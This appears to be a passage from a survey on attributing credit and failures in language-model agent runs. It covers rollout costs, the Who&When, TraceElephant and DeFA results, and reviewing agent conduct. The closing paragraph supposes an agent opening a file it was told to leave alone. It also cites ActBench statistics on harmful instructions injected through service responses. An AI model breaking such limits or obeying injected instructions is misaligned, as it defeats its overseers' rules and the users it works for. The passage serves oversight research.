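| Success rates | Gap | Rollouts per action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.50 | About 10 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.10 | About 200 |
| 0.86 and 0.84 | 0.02 | About 5,000 |

The number of rollouts needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an effect one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many. Confirming a disastrous mistake therefore takes few rollouts, but confirming the small effects that make up most of a long run takes a great many.

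Agents in the software-repair set-up that Zhang cites take 64 turns on average. Testing every turn of a 64-turn run against one alternative, with 200 rollouts for each action, takes 25,600 rollouts. Each rollout covers half a run on average, so the total is equivalent to about 12,800 complete runs. Zhang notes that resetting a software environment can take from seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds each, the resets alone would occupy one machine for about nine days. Even if no turn mattered, 64 tests at the 5 per cent level would flag about three turns by chance. Correcting for this raises the requirement from 200 to about 440 rollouts per action.

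Checking a credit method takes far fewer rollouts than checking every action. Suppose a critic picks the better of two actions in each of 200 states. The tester restores each state twice, once to run each action. If the critic's choices are better by 0.10 on average, the tester has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with these 400 rollouts, but learns almost nothing about any single state. A critic can still pass this test while being wrong about some kinds of state, so the tester needs enough cases of each kind that matters. Zhang regards scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges as stand-ins for credit until someone has compared them with such measurements.

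### Environments with known credit

In a small artificial environment where every state and probability is known, a researcher can calculate the credit exactly by working backwards from the final rewards to find Q and V in every state. The researcher can then compare a method's estimates with the exact credit for each action.

Pignatelli and colleagues separate three difficulties that a designer can vary in such environments: delayed effects, weak influence of actions, and transpositions, where many routes lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep the action effect at 0.10 and add idle steps before the reward, or keep the delay fixed and shrink the effect to 0.02. If a method's errors grow in the first case but not in the second, its weakness is delay, which a single final score would not show.

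When more than one action can secure the same reward, two reasonable measures of credit can disagree. If either of two keys opens a door and the agent always picks up both, the restored-state test gives each key zero credit, because an agent that leaves one behind still has the other. Yet leaving both behind would lose the whole reward. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages what each action contributes over every order in which the two could be added, which gives each key half the credit. The restored-state test is useful for deciding whether to change one action while keeping the rest of the policy the same, and the Shapley value is useful for dividing a result among actions that can substitute for one another.

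*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) offers both kinds of measurement. The method changes one step of an agent's run, continues from there with the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Shah tested it on artificial causal models with planted answers. In one model, the method found the decisive step. In another, where two steps interacted, it gave those steps Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step about zero. The total was 0.909, and the exact value was 0.91. These results show that the calculation works when replay is perfect, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah does not report how closely replays of real agents match the original runs.

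Zhang calls for shared benchmarks that are closer to real work, with saved states at points where the designers have made the choice matter. Each would come with a stated alternative, a noise floor and a margin of error. According to Zhang's survey, no such standard suite exists yet.

### Tracing a failure from its log

Reviewers often have only the log of a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model can find the cause in such a log. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on questions that require research. Each failure has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

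Three experts assigned the labels by studying the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels and settled those by discussion. So although the definition is causal, the labels are expert opinions about what a correction would have done.

GPT-4o was best at naming the right agent when it read the whole log at once, and it was correct in 53.5 per cent of cases. It was best at naming the right step when it read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, and it was correct in 14.2 per cent of cases. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would score about 21 per cent for agents and 12 per cent for steps, so GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell almost to zero.

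Part of the problem was missing information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures, because the logs recorded what the agents wrote but not what they received. As in the example of the operator and the stalled server, a better judge can't recover what the record leaves out. The paper's dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs and environments that can be rerun. With the full record, an agent that searched the logs named the right component in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17 per cent.

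Letting the judge rerun the system from the steps it suspected raised step accuracy to 33.3 per cent, which means it matched the labelled step in about six more of the 220 failures. This small gain is not evidence against the restored-state test itself, because the judge tested only steps it already suspected, and the labels it had to match were again expert opinions. When the experts first labelled the steps independently, their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

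The right label also depends on which convention is used. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. Who&When defines the first agent's error as the decisive one, because correcting it would have prevented the failure. TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, because the run could still have been saved until the checker let the invented fact through. Neither answer is wrong, but a judge trained on one convention will score lower when graded under the other.

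Who&When Pro, a larger successor, uses experiments instead of opinions. Its makers put a single error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But where chance affects the rest of the run, one failure is weak evidence that the error caused it. If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, even a harmless change will be followed by failure in one case out of five. Repeating the run with and without the error would rule this out.

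The newest methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how suspicious steps affected the result. In one Who&When case, the system had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another misread it at step 16 and left out a film, and step 19 gave the answer five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the error, which matches the label.

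The table compares DeFA with a judge that reads the whole log at once, both using the model GLM-5.2. The Who&When Pro results cover 300 text runs.

| | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within three steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA's large lead almost disappears when an answer within three steps counts as correct. The simple judge usually finds the right part of the log but not the right step. But many of these logs have ten steps or fewer, so getting within three is not very hard. The simple judge is about four times as accurate on Pro as on Who&When. A single planted error in an otherwise sound run may be easier to spot than one of several natural mistakes, and the labels are less open to dispute. A high score on planted errors is therefore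 a poor guide to accuracy on natural failures.

DeFA named the responsible agent in 72.3 per cent of the Who&When cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is coarser than step accuracy because an agent may act many times, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Deng and colleagues also used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the agents' written instructions, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points. This gain shows that the diagnoses are useful but, like any final score, doesn't show that each one was right.

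### Reviewing what an agent did

DeFA's step accuracy on the 184 Who&When failures is 52.7 per cent, so a trainer who penalised the step it named in each failure would penalise the wrong one about 87 times. That is too unreliable for blaming a single action, but good enough for choosing where to start reading.

Counting blame over many failures is more promising. In the hand-built system in Who&When, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures, though they were wrong about many individual cases. This works only if the judge recognises each agent's errors at roughly similar rates. Suppose agent A causes 60 per cent of failures and agent B the rest, and the judge recognises 60 per cent of A's errors but 90 per cent of B's. It will blame B for 60 per cent of the failures. Shah warns that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually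 not the step that decided on it, which is a likely source of such bias.

Counts can also reflect which situations the agents were in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a safety benchmark in which harmful instructions reach an agent through various channels. Responses from online services carried the instructions in 84.6 per cent of the tasks and 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, so their large share of the successes does not by itself show that they are more dangerous. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between channels.

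For a serious finding about one run, the judge can pick a few steps to check with a restored-state test. Testing three steps with 200 rollouts for each action takes 1,200 rollouts instead of 25,600. If a step cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4, about ten rollouts for each action would usually reveal the drop. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should rest on such an experiment, or on a method that others have validated against experiments.

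They add that the tester must decide which part of the history to change. Suppose an agent damages a file and an error message then appears in its log. If the tester deletes the message but leaves the file damaged, the test measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the tester must go back to a point before the damage.

Even a perfect account of why a run failed would leave out some of what a reviewer of conduct needs to know. An agent may open a file it was told to leave alone, gain nothing, and succeed exactly as it would have otherwise. Because the action has no effect on the return, a search for the causes of failures will never find it. The reviewer has to check such actions against the rules directly.
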